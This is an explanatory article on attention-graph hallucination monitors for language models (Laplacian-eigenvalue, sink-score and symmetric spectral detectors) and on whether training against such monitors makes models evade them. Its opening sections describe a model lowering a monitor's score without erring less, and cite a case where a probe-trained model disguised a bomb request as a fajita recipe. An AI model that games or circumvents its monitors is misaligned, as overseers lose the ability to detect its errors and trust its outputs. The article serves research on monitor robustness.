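# Can training pressure change attention-graph spectra so that internal monitors miss hallucinations?

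## What is an attention-graph monitor, and what would evading it mean?

An attention-graph monitor uses a language model's attention weights to estimate whether the model's answer is a hallucination, meaning that it is false or lacks support in the source the model was working from. The model computes these weights as it writes, and they set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on itself and on the tokens before it. The monitor treats the weights as a network and measures that network's properties. Interest in monitoring models' internal computation has grown partly because developers expect to learn less from the text models write. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a concern at the AI company Anthropic that capable models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

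Suppose a team has such a detector, and it scores false answers higher than true ones on held-out questions. The team is about to fine-tune its model and cannot fact-check thousands of long answers. Because the detector takes little compute and scores every answer, the team considers adding a penalty for high scores to the training objective. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) took this step with a related detector, which reads a model's hidden activations instead of its attention. It rewarded a model for retracting or correcting doubtful claims, and used the detector to grade the corrections at about a ninetieth of the cost of the original source of labels.

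If the team goes ahead, the scores will probably fall. The team then has to find out whether the model makes fewer errors or the detector has stopped registering them. In the second case, the team has gained nothing and lost a working detector.

### From attention weights to a graph

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a matching score with that token and every earlier one. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With three tokens and scores of 2, 0 and 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The weights are always positive and sum to 1, so a head can raise the weight on one token only by lowering it on others.

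Stacking these rows, one per token, gives the attention map. For the words "Rome fell in", one head's map might look like this:

| | on "Rome" | on "fell" | on "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" draws | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "fell" draws | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "in" draws | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The entries at the upper right are zero because the model generates text in order. When it processes "fell", the word "in" does not yet exist, so "fell" cannot draw on it. During training the whole text is available at once, so a mask forces the same entries to zero to keep the model from copying the word it should predict. A matrix with only zeros above the diagonal is called lower-triangular.

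Each token has a list of numbers called its value vector, and the head's output at a token is the weighted sum of the value vectors up to that point. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) writes this as O_u = Σ A_ui V_i, where A_ui is the weight that token u places on token i and V_i is the value vector of token i. The attention map contains the weights but not the value vectors, so two heads with identical maps can pass on quite different content.

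The map becomes a graph if each token is treated as a node and each nonzero weight as an edge. In the example, "in" has an edge of weight 0.67 to "Rome", an edge of weight 0.09 to "fell" and a loop of weight 0.24 to itself. The graph is directed, since "in" draws on "Rome" but not the reverse. Each head in each layer produces its own graph, so a fairly small model such as Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, produces 1,024 graphs for a single answer.

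### Laplacians, eigenvalues, probes and AUROC

A thousand graphs have too many weights to compare one by one, and answers of different lengths give graphs of different sizes. Graph theory has a standard way to summarize graphs, using a matrix called the Laplacian. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where A is the matrix of edge weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges. For two nodes joined by one undirected edge of weight w, the Laplacian has the rows (w, −w) and (−w, w).

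A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix if multiplying some nonzero vector by the matrix gives λ times that vector. The two-node Laplacian sends (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, −1) to (2w, −2w), so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2w. These two numbers are the matrix's spectrum. As the edge weakens, 2w shrinks, and when the edge vanishes, the graph splits into two pieces and both eigenvalues are zero. Eigenvalues therefore summarize how a graph is connected, and training can affect them because they generally change when edge weights change.

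For a directed graph, researchers must also choose which edges count towards a node's degree, and their approaches differ. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) keeps the direction of the edges and uses the largest Laplacian eigenvalues as the detector's input. *CHORD* (2026), a study of detectors that transfer between models, adapts this method by first making the attention map symmetric.

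To predict from the eigenvalues whether an answer is false, the monitor needs a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues use logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. For example, a sum of 0 becomes 50% and a sum of 2 becomes 88%. They asked a larger language model to judge each answer to a factual question, and labelled incorrect answers as hallucinations. The probe learns to reproduce those labels, including any mistakes in them.

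Researchers usually grade a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores two false answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of a false and a true answer, it misranks only 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. If all four scores were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a monitor that flags scores above 0.5 would no longer flag anything. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector works at its chosen cutoff.

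### Three ways for training to press on the detector

The most forceful option is a direct penalty, where the team adds the monitor's score to the training loss and lets gradients pass through the monitor into the model. Gradients are the directions in which to adjust the model's weights. With reward shaping, the team instead lowers the model's reward in reinforcement learning when an answer scores high, and no gradient passes through the monitor.

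A formula shows what separates the two. Write s(y) for the monitor's score on a text y, and π(y) for the probability that the model writes y. Both depend on the model's weights. In a simplified form of an equation from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the gradient of the average score is

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)].

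The term with log π makes the model less likely to write high-scoring texts. The term E[∇s(y)] changes the model's internal activity on a given text, so the same false sentence can get a lower score because the model distributes its attention differently while processing it. A direct penalty includes this second term, but reward shaping does not.

Reward shaping still doesn't guarantee that the monitor stays accurate. As Fel and colleagues point out, every update changes the model's weights, and with them the internal quantities that the monitor measures. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by computing their rewards on a copy of the original model with its weights fixed. A given text then keeps the same score throughout training, and the model can improve its reward only by writing different text, which may or may not be truer. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals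 In Training*, which defends research on all these methods, lists as an open question how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes through it.

A team can also leave the score out of training and use it only to choose among finished candidates. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is a different kind of pressure from training on the score. In its example, 10 out of 100 training attempts produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes nine in ten aligned models and one in ten misaligned ones, so 9 of each pass, and a developer who discards failures until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If a developer instead penalizes failure during training, and every misaligned model that fails has weights close to those of one that passes, the post guesses that the chance stays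 near 10%, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. The post acknowledges that this 10% is an intuition about the path training takes, whereas the 50% follows from the arithmetic.

The advantage of selection also depends on optimistic assumptions. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds and good models are twice as likely as bad ones to pass, selection raises the chance of getting a good model from 1% to about 2%. One commenter objected that training attempts are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because if one idea fails, the others may fail for the same reason. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful when kept out of training and others when used in it.

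For a hallucination monitor, the candidates could be checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training) or several answers to one question. Prasad and colleagues chose among answers at test time, sampling 32 proposed corrections and keeping the one their probes scored best. Choosing among answers does not change the model, so the attention map for any given text stays the same. But with many candidates, the answer with the lowest hallucination score may well be a false one that the monitor misses, and a larger pool contains more such answers.

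### Four reasons for a falling score

Suppose that before training the model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, and the monitor flags 36 answers. After training it flags 9. These invented figures are compatible with quite different states of affairs:

| What happened | Flagged | False answers | True answers | No factual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model errs less | 9 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
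| Evasion | 9 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| The model says less | 9 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Drift | 9 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

A model evades the monitor when training pressure lowers the monitor's score but the model errs as often as before. The score can also fall because the model declines, hedges, or answers an easier question than the one the user asked. Some of this may be welcome, such as an "I don't know" when the model lacks the answer, but counting only false answers would overstate the gain. In experiments on harmful requests, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model trained against a probe answered a request for bomb-making instructions by describing a "bomb" as a delicious dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. With an attention-graph monitor, changing the wording also changes the graph, because the graph depends on which tokens the answer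 contains and how many.

Drift means that the model has changed for reasons unrelated to the detector, and the detector no longer fits it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a case from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A probe fitted before training separated problems with derivable answers, which got positive scores, from problems without them. After training, the average score on underivable problems was also above the cutoff, at +2 to +13 across ten runs, while derivable problems averaged +22 to +27. The probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its old cutoff it would have passed most of the underivable ones as derivable.

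The team sees only the column of flagged answers, which is the same in every row. Filling in the other columns requires checking the answers against a source of facts that does not depend on the monitor. Evasion and drift would still have identical rows, because they differ only in their cause. A comparison run with the same training data and no monitor in the objective would help to separate them. If the score falls there too, pressure on the monitor cannot be the whole explanation. Fel and colleagues measure behaviour separately from the training penalty because a lower penalty does not establish that the behaviour has gone.

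Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* puts this observation, known as Goodhart's law, in terms of probability. When a model writes answers without any pressure on the monitor's score, an answer with a low score may be very likely to be true. If training then aims for low scores, the share of true answers may be no higher than it originally was across all scores. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats this as the central concern about training on probes. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and low scores can still indicate true answers if becoming more accurate is the easiest way for the model to lower its score.

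A model can learn to evade a monitor without intending to. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that lower the loss. If shifting attention lowers the penalty steeply and recalling facts better lowers it only slightly, the update will mostly shift attention. Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation" because they would rather not "lend intentions to backpropagation", the algorithm that computes the gradients. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a monitor has to be extremely robust if a model can do well at its task only by defeating it, but that if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, defeating the monitor only has to be harder than that.

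## What does the Laplacian-eigenvalue detector measure?

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues introduced the LapEigvals detector in 2025. They based it on the hypothesis that some form of bottleneck in the flow of information disturbs a model's attention when it hallucinates. The Laplacian eigenvalues of a graph can reveal bottlenecks, where a few edges carry most of the connection between two parts of the graph.

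As a first check, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and compared each head's ten largest eigenvalues between true and false answers. The values differed significantly (p < 0.05) in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for AttentionScore, an earlier measure computed from attention maps. This comparison favours the eigenvalues, because the researchers counted each of the ten as a separate data point, and a test with ten times as much data can detect smaller differences. A difference between true and false answers also doesn't show that a bottleneck produced it. How the detector computes its eigenvalues gives a better idea of what they measure.

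### From attention maps to a probability

The detector first gives every token a degree. The weights that a token places always sum to 1 and would not distinguish one token from another, so Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues use the weights that it receives, from itself and from every token after it. Early tokens have more opportunities to receive attention than late ones, so the detector divides the total by the number of tokens that could have attended to the token in question:

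d_i = Σ A_ui / (T − i + 1).

Here T is the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and the sum runs over token i and every token after it. Researchers also call this average the token's sink score, after attention sinks. An attention sink is a token that receives much attention from later tokens regardless of its own meaning, such as the start-of-text marker.

The detector uses these degrees to form the Laplacian L = D − A, sorts its eigenvalues and keeps the k largest. Sorting removes the link between each eigenvalue and its token, but makes answers of different lengths comparable. The detector does this for every head in every layer and joins the results into one list.

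With k = 100, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B give 102,400 numbers per answer, but the largest question set in the study had about 10,000 questions, so a probe trained on all these numbers could easily fit noise. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of inputs that vary most across the data, reduces the list to 512 numbers. Logistic regression then turns these into a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

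Because PCA is linear, each eigenvalue still has one fixed coefficient. That coefficient can be positive for one head and negative for another, so large eigenvalues do not in general indicate hallucination.

### The eigenvalues are the diagonal entries

Finding the eigenvalues of a large matrix normally takes a lot of computation. LapEigvals avoids it because the attention map has only zeros above the diagonal, and so does its Laplacian. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the numbers λ for which the determinant of L − λI is zero, where I is the identity matrix. For a triangular matrix, this determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, (L_11 − λ)(L_22 − λ)…(L_TT − λ), which is zero exactly when λ equals one of the L_ii. Each diagonal entry is a degree minus a self-attention weight. Writing s_i for the sink score of token i, its eigenvalue is therefore

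λ_i = s_i − A_ii.

The 2025 paper used the diagonal as a shortcut. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz pointed out in 2026 that the diagonal also shows what the detector measures, which is the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself.

A map with four tokens shows the calculation:

| | on token 1 | on token 2 | on token 3 | on token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 draws | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
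| Token 2 draws | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 draws | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Token 4 draws | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total received | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sink score | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Four tokens can attend to token 1, so its sink score is 2.2/4 = 0.55. Its self-attention is 1, so its eigenvalue is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45. Token 2 has a sink score of 1.5/3 = 0.50 and a self-attention of 0.3, so its eigenvalue is 0.50 − 0.3 = 0.20.

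The 2025 and 2026 papers give slightly different formulas for the average, which looks like a difference in indexing rather than method. The 2025 paper divides by the number of nonzero entries in the token's column, which gives the figures above. The 2026 paper divides by T − i, which equals that number only if tokens are numbered from 0. That paper's own definitions number them from 1, so T − i would give token 1 a sink score of 2.2/3, or about 0.73, and would require dividing by zero for the last token.

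The first token's eigenvalue can never be positive. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1, and its sink score is an average of weights that cannot exceed 1. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0 because the only attention it receives is its own. So although the first token is usually the strongest sink in a text, it can never rank above the last token in the detector's sorted list, and in a long text it will usually fall outside the top k.

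Suppose that every token in a head places all its attention on the first one. The first token then has a sink score of 1 and an eigenvalue of 0. The other tokens receive no attention, even from themselves, so their eigenvalues are also 0. The most extreme sink possible thus produces a spectrum of zeros. Only a token after the first can have a positive eigenvalue, and only if it receives more attention on average than it gives itself. The largest eigenvalues therefore correspond to secondary sinks, and the first token affects them only indirectly, by taking attention away from the other tokens.

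The eigenvalues also do not show which tokens attend to a given token. If row 3 of the map changed to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and row 4 to (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), tokens 3 and 4 would draw on the earlier text differently, but each token would receive the same total attention, so all four eigenvalues would stay the same. In LapEigvals, off-diagonal weights do enter through the averages in D, though only as a total for each token, so *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) goes too far in objecting that the Laplacian construction discards "off-diagonal routing mass". The paper also objects that the sum of the degrees grows with the length of the text. That sum equals T if the degrees are raw totals, but with averages it cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about 7.5 for a thousand tokens.

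This loss of detail matters because two heads can favour a sink to a similar extent but function differently. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) distinguishes a head that has collapsed onto a sink from one that sends much of its attention to a sink but still passes different information to different tokens. When the paper compared examples of each, several existing summaries of attention, including one derived from the Laplacian's diagonal, gave the two heads similar scores. However, those summaries reduce a head to one number, while LapEigvals keeps up to 100, so its probe may have more information for telling such heads apart.

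All this weakens the original idea that the eigenvalues detect bottlenecks. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, had already objected that Laplacian eigenvalues reflect many properties of a graph besides bottlenecks, and that the 2025 paper did not show how the eigenvalues change when a model hallucinates. The diagonal identity adds a more basic problem, because it means each eigenvalue in LapEigvals belongs to a single token, while a bottleneck is a property of the whole graph. Detectors that first make the attention graph symmetric do get eigenvalues that depend on the whole pattern of connections.

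### How well LapEigvals separates true answers from false ones

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues tested the detector on three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5. The models answered questions from six datasets at two settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. GPT-4o mini judged the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers discarded the answers it marked as refusals, so the probe was never trained on any. They used 80% of the remaining answers for training and 20% for testing.

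On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B at the higher temperature, LapEigvals reached an AUROC of 0.889, while a probe using the eigenvalues of the raw attention map reached 0.843. The attention map is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are the self-attention weights. LapEigvals combines self-attention with the attention each token receives, so the gap of 0.046 is roughly what attention from later tokens adds. LapEigvals scored highest among the attention-based methods in 14 of the 18 model-dataset pairs at this temperature.

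LapEigvals kept its advantage at small k. On TriviaQA, it did better with five eigenvalues per head than the raw-map probe did with 100. Its AUROC also varied little with wording, from 0.882 to 0.895 across four different prompts. At the lower temperature, the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.780 on TriviaQA, while all 32 layers together reached 0.872. The reported figures may be slightly high, because the researchers tried five values of k, reported the best one, and describe no separate set of answers for choosing it.

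The probe lost accuracy when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.827 | 0.818 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| HaluEval | 0.873 | 0.813 |
| CoQA | 0.830 | 0.702 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.829 | 0.522 |

The loss is small for NQ-Open, which, like TriviaQA, consists of short factual questions. It is larger for CoQA, where the inputs are longer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions can prompt the model to repeat popular misconceptions, the transferred probe does little better than guessing.

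The paper suggests that TruthfulQA's small size or its imbalance between true and false answers may be responsible. The dataset has 817 questions, so the test split holds at most about 160 answers, which makes any score noisy. But the transferred probe was trained on TriviaQA, so a shortage of training examples in TruthfulQA cannot have hurt it, and AUROC does not in itself depend on the balance between classes. The two datasets may also contain different kinds of error. A model may process a common misconception much like a fact it has learned correctly, and a probe trained on failures to recall trivia would then have little to detect. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

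### SinkProbe

Since each eigenvalue is a sink score minus self-attention, the subtraction may be unnecessary. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz proposed SinkProbe, a detector that omits it. SinkProbe takes the k largest sink scores from every head and passes them to logistic regression without PCA. For the four-token map with k = 2, SinkProbe would use 0.55 and 0.50, whereas LapEigvals would use 0.20 and 0. The 0.55 comes from the most attended token, which supplies neither of the LapEigvals values.

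The researchers compared the two, along with other attention-based detectors, on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, two of which contain mathematical problems. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, except those in one mathematics dataset, which a program could check. The researchers trained and tested each detector five times on different splits of the data. SinkProbe had the highest average AUROC in 23 of the 28 model-dataset pairs.

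Most of the margins were small. On NQ-Open with Llama-3.1-8B, SinkProbe averaged 0.789 and LapEigvals 0.787, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.027. SinkProbe had its clearest lead on UMWP, a set of math word problems, where it reached 0.879 with Llama-3.1-8B and the next best method reached 0.838. On the same dataset with Llama-3.2-3B, however, a probe using only self-attention scored 0.809 and SinkProbe 0.757. We can conclude little from a single comparison like the one on NQ-Open, but the pattern across 28 pairs is fair evidence that a detector can work without the subtraction.

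To see which sink scores the probe needs, the researchers retrained it with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of its coefficients to exactly zero. The retrained probes kept about 1% to 4% of the scores, with comparable accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe kept 38 of 6,720 scores on the mathematics dataset GSM8K and 204 on NQ-Open. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, it kept 510 of 12,800 on NQ-Open. The remaining scores came from many layers, with the middle and final layers contributing most.

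These counts show how few features are enough, but more features may carry information. When several heads behave alike, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, even if any of them would have worked. SHAP, a second measure of importance, spread importance over more features, although its highest-ranked ones largely matched those the L1 probe kept.

The most frequent sinks in both the prompt and the answer were special markers, spaces, punctuation and formatting, which carry little meaning. The highest-scoring sink is almost always in the prompt and is typically the marker that opens the text. Lower-ranked sinks are more often in the generated answer, and they add useful information, since accuracy rose markedly when the researchers increased k from 2 to 5. Much of what SinkProbe uses is therefore attention to tokens that do not state the doubtful fact. How much this attention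 affects the output depends on value vectors, which the attention map omits. The researchers describe the signal as correlational.

### Do other attention-based detectors also measure sinks?

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz argue that attention sinks underlie three other detectors as well:

- AttentionScore uses the log-determinant of the attention map. A triangular matrix has a determinant equal to the product of its diagonal entries, so this score is the average logarithm of the self-attention weights.
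- LookbackLens compares, for each token of the answer, the average attention it pays to the answer so far with the average attention it pays to the prompt.
- Topological divergence turns attention into distance, with a weight of 0.6 becoming a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It merges the prompt into a single node and measures the total length of the shortest tree that connects the answer's tokens to it.

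A small change to the four-token map shows how close these relationships are. Suppose tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt, tokens 3 and 4 are the answer, and token 3 shifts 0.3 of its attention from token 2 to token 1. Its row changes from (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sink scores | 0.55, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.625, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | −0.45, 0.20, 0, 0 | −0.375, 0.10, 0, 0 |
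| Average log of self-attention | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| Share of attention on the answer (tokens 3 and 4) | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Length of the shortest tree | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The sink scores and Laplacian eigenvalues change, and the other three measures do not. Only LapEigvals has an exact algebraic relationship with sink scores.

The other links are tendencies that arise because each row of the map sums to 1. When a sink takes a larger share of a token's attention, less remains for the token itself, which usually lowers the log-determinant. A sink inside the answer increases later tokens' attention to the answer, which LookbackLens measures through its lookback ratio. A sink in the prompt has the opposite effect on the ratio, even if the model attends to nothing else in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that lookback ratios and sink scores "are not algebraically related". For topological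 divergence, a heavily attended token is close to many others, so the shortest tree is likely to pass through it.

In the SinkProbe experiments, the detectors often scored similarly. On HaluEval with Llama-3.1-8B, the log-determinant probe reached 0.849, LapEigvals 0.878, LookbackLens 0.879, topological divergence 0.881 and SinkProbe 0.890. All five could be picking up a common signal, but different signals of about equal strength would also produce similar scores. The case for a common signal would be stronger if a probe that combined all the features did no better than SinkProbe alone.

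### Tests by other groups

Jalilifard and colleagues reran LapEigvals as the main baseline for their own detector. They used four models, two datasets and two temperatures, and followed the original set-up except that GPT-4 supplied the labels. LapEigvals scored between 0.73 and 0.84. On NQ-Open with Llama-3.1-8B at the higher temperature, it scored 0.762, compared with 0.827 in the original paper. The change in labelling may explain part of the gap. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand on 100 prompts and found 87% to 92% of them correct, depending on which model had written the answers. With around one label in ten wrong, a difference of a few points between studies is hard to interpret.

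Jalilifard and colleagues' own detector uses the degrees of connected pairs of tokens and the entropy of attention, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It beat LapEigvals in 15 of the 16 settings. A new method usually does well in the paper that introduces it, but here both detectors were tested on the same answers and labels. They also criticize LapEigvals for needing long texts, because a map with fewer than 100 tokens does not have 100 eigenvalues. But prompt tokens count towards this minimum, and the good results with k = 5 suggest that a smaller k would often be enough.

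Their analysis also showed that the attention patterns accompanying hallucinated answers differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was spread more widely over earlier tokens. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, most heads had more self-attention. More self-attention affects a token's eigenvalue directly, whereas a wider spread affects it by changing how much attention each earlier token receives. Coefficients that suit one of these models may therefore be wrong for another.

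In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reimplemented LapEigvals with ten eigenvalues per head and a small neural network in place of logistic regression. They tested it on four datasets and four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms separately for true and false answers, then averages the two scores. Macro-F1 depends on a cutoff, so these results can't be compared directly with AUROC. LapEigvals' average score on each model ranged from 70.8 to 72.9 out of 100, compared with 70.7 to 74.2 for TSV, a detector that uses hidden states. LapEigvals therefore works when another group implements it and on a much larger model, but it has no clear advantage over a probe on hidden states.

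Moving a trained probe from one model to another is harder. The original detector cannot transfer between models with different numbers of layers or heads, because the list of features changes length. *CHORD* tested its modified, symmetric version by training on two families of models and testing on a third. Average AUROCs ranged from about 0.49 to 0.51, roughly the same as guessing. Probes on hidden states did hardly better, at no more than about 0.53. Semantic entropy, which needs no training and measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached about 0.70. These results are only weak evidence about the original form of LapEigvals, but they give no reason to expect a probe fitted to one model to work on another.

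*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) removed the probe and used the eigenvalues without labels. The method samples many answers to the same question at increasing temperatures and measures the distance between their features and those of the answer being tested. It flags the answer if this distance first falls and then rises sharply. On a multilingual benchmark, the version with a linear distance measure scored between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the model and on k. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, it scored 0.512, while a method that compared the sampled texts themselves scored 0.828.

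This tests the features, not LapEigvals, which was never meant to work without labels, but it suggests how much the labels contribute. AttentionScore allows a cleaner comparison because the same numbers can be used with or without a probe. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the 2025 paper reports 0.532 when the log-determinants of all heads are summed and 0.842 when a trained probe weights each head separately. The corresponding figures in the 2026 paper are 0.678 and 0.827. Summing the heads loses much of the signal, probably because errors raise the measure in some heads and lower it in others, and the probe needs labelled answers to learn the direction for each head.

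## What do detectors built on symmetric attention graphs measure?

The eigenvalues in LapEigvals equal the Laplacian's diagonal entries only because an attention map is triangular. Another family of detectors first removes the triangular shape, by averaging the map with its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged):

W = (A + Aᵀ)/2.

If "fell" places 0.80 of its attention on "Rome", the symmetrized graph has an undirected edge of weight 0.40 between the two words. Most of spectral graph theory concerns undirected graphs, whose Laplacians have real, non-negative eigenvalues. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) symmetrizes attention maps to use that theory. It also averages the heads within each layer, so Llama-3.1-8B yields 32 graphs per text instead of 1,024.

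The eigenvalues of L = D − W depend on the whole pattern of connections, as two invented maps show:

| | Map P | Map Q |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 draws | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 draws | 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| Token 3 draws | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| Token 4 draws | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
| LapEigvals eigenvalues | −0.525, −0.333, −0.05, 0 | −0.525, −0.333, −0.05, 0 |
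| Symmetric eigenvalues | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |

Every token receives the same total attention in both maps, so LapEigvals gives the same values for both. In map P, token 3 attends mainly to token 1 and token 4 mainly to token 2, so the graph nearly splits into two pairs. In map Q, tokens 3 and 4 each attend equally to tokens 1 and 2, so the graph is more strongly connected. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric graph is 0.2 for P and 0.5 for Q.

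The symmetric spectrum loses the direction of attention. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 each place half their attention on token 1 and half on themselves. In a second case, token 2 attends only to itself, and token 3 splits its attention equally between tokens 1 and 2. Both symmetric graphs have two edges of weight 0.25 that meet at one token, so both have eigenvalues 0, 0.25 and 0.75, even though two tokens attend to a third in the first case and one token attends to two others in the second. *Self-Attention as Transport* proves in general that such spectra are the same for an attention map and its transpose. The paper lists LapEigvals as an affected detector, but this does not fit the original method, which computes degrees only from attention received, so the degrees change when the map is transposed.

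### Four measures

The second-smallest eigenvalue is called the Fiedler value. It has a useful formula:

λ₂ = min Σ W_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of tokens, and the minimum is over all ways of giving each token a number x_i so that the numbers sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. The sum is small if strongly connected tokens can have similar numbers, which is possible when the graph has two parts with little weight between them.

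If every token attends only to the first, the symmetric graph is a star with a Fiedler value of 0.5 for any sequence length. The LapEigvals eigenvalues for the same attention map are all zero. If each token instead attends only to the one before it, the graph is a chain, and its Fiedler value is about 0.05 for 10 tokens and 0.0005 for 100.

The other three measures also use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at a given layer. Dirichlet energy puts these into the same sum:

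E = Σ W_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the hidden state of token i. The energy is low when tokens with strong connections have similar hidden states. Smoothness rescales it to S = 1 − E/(λ_N ‖H‖²), where λ_N is the largest eigenvalue and ‖H‖² is the sum of the squares of all the hidden-state numbers. If the hidden states in the example were the single numbers 1, −1, 1 and −1, the energy would be 0.8 in map P and 2.0 in map Q, and the smoothness 0.75 and 0.375.

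Spectral entropy and the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) come from splitting the hidden states into components, one for each eigenvector of the Laplacian. Components with large eigenvalues vary sharply between connected tokens, much as high frequencies in sound vary quickly over time. If p_m is the share of ‖H‖² in component m, with eigenvalues in ascending order, then

spectral entropy = −Σ p_m log p_m, and HFER = Σ p_m over the upper half of the components.

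In map P, the hidden states 1, −1, 1, −1 belong entirely to the component with eigenvalue 0.2, so both measures are zero. Entropy is highest, at log N for N tokens, when all components have equal shares.

Of the four, only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone. The other three can change while every attention weight stays the same.

### First results on small models

Noël (2025) compared true statements with invented false ones in three GPT-2 family models, with three runs per model. Contradictions such as "Two plus two equals seven" raised the final-layer HFER from about 0.13 to 0.21. Other factual errors hardly changed the HFER but had slightly higher Fiedler values, for example 0.81 instead of 0.77 in GPT-2.

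The Fiedler value fell instead in three newer models, including Llama-3.2-1B (from 0.76 to 0.73) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 0.80 to 0.20). The paper describes both patterns as "connectivity drift", but building a detector requires knowing which direction indicates an error. Noël's detector flags high Fiedler values, so it would miss the large drop in Qwen2.5-7B.

Noël tested that detector on 50 true and 30 false samples. It classified 71 of the 80 correctly (88.75%), compared with 75% for a method based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Calling every sample true would have scored 62.5%. Noël optimized a separate threshold for each subject area and describes no data for this other than the 80 samples, so the 88.75% is probably too high.

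### Catching 213 of 217 hallucinated tool calls

In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) applied the four measures to tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. A call counted as a hallucination if it looked well formed but had an invented function name, a wrong parameter value or a similar fault. Three models each made 1,000 calls on general tasks, with hallucination rates of 20% to 22%. Llama-3.1-8B made another 1,000 calls on financial tasks, and 61.3% of those were hallucinations.

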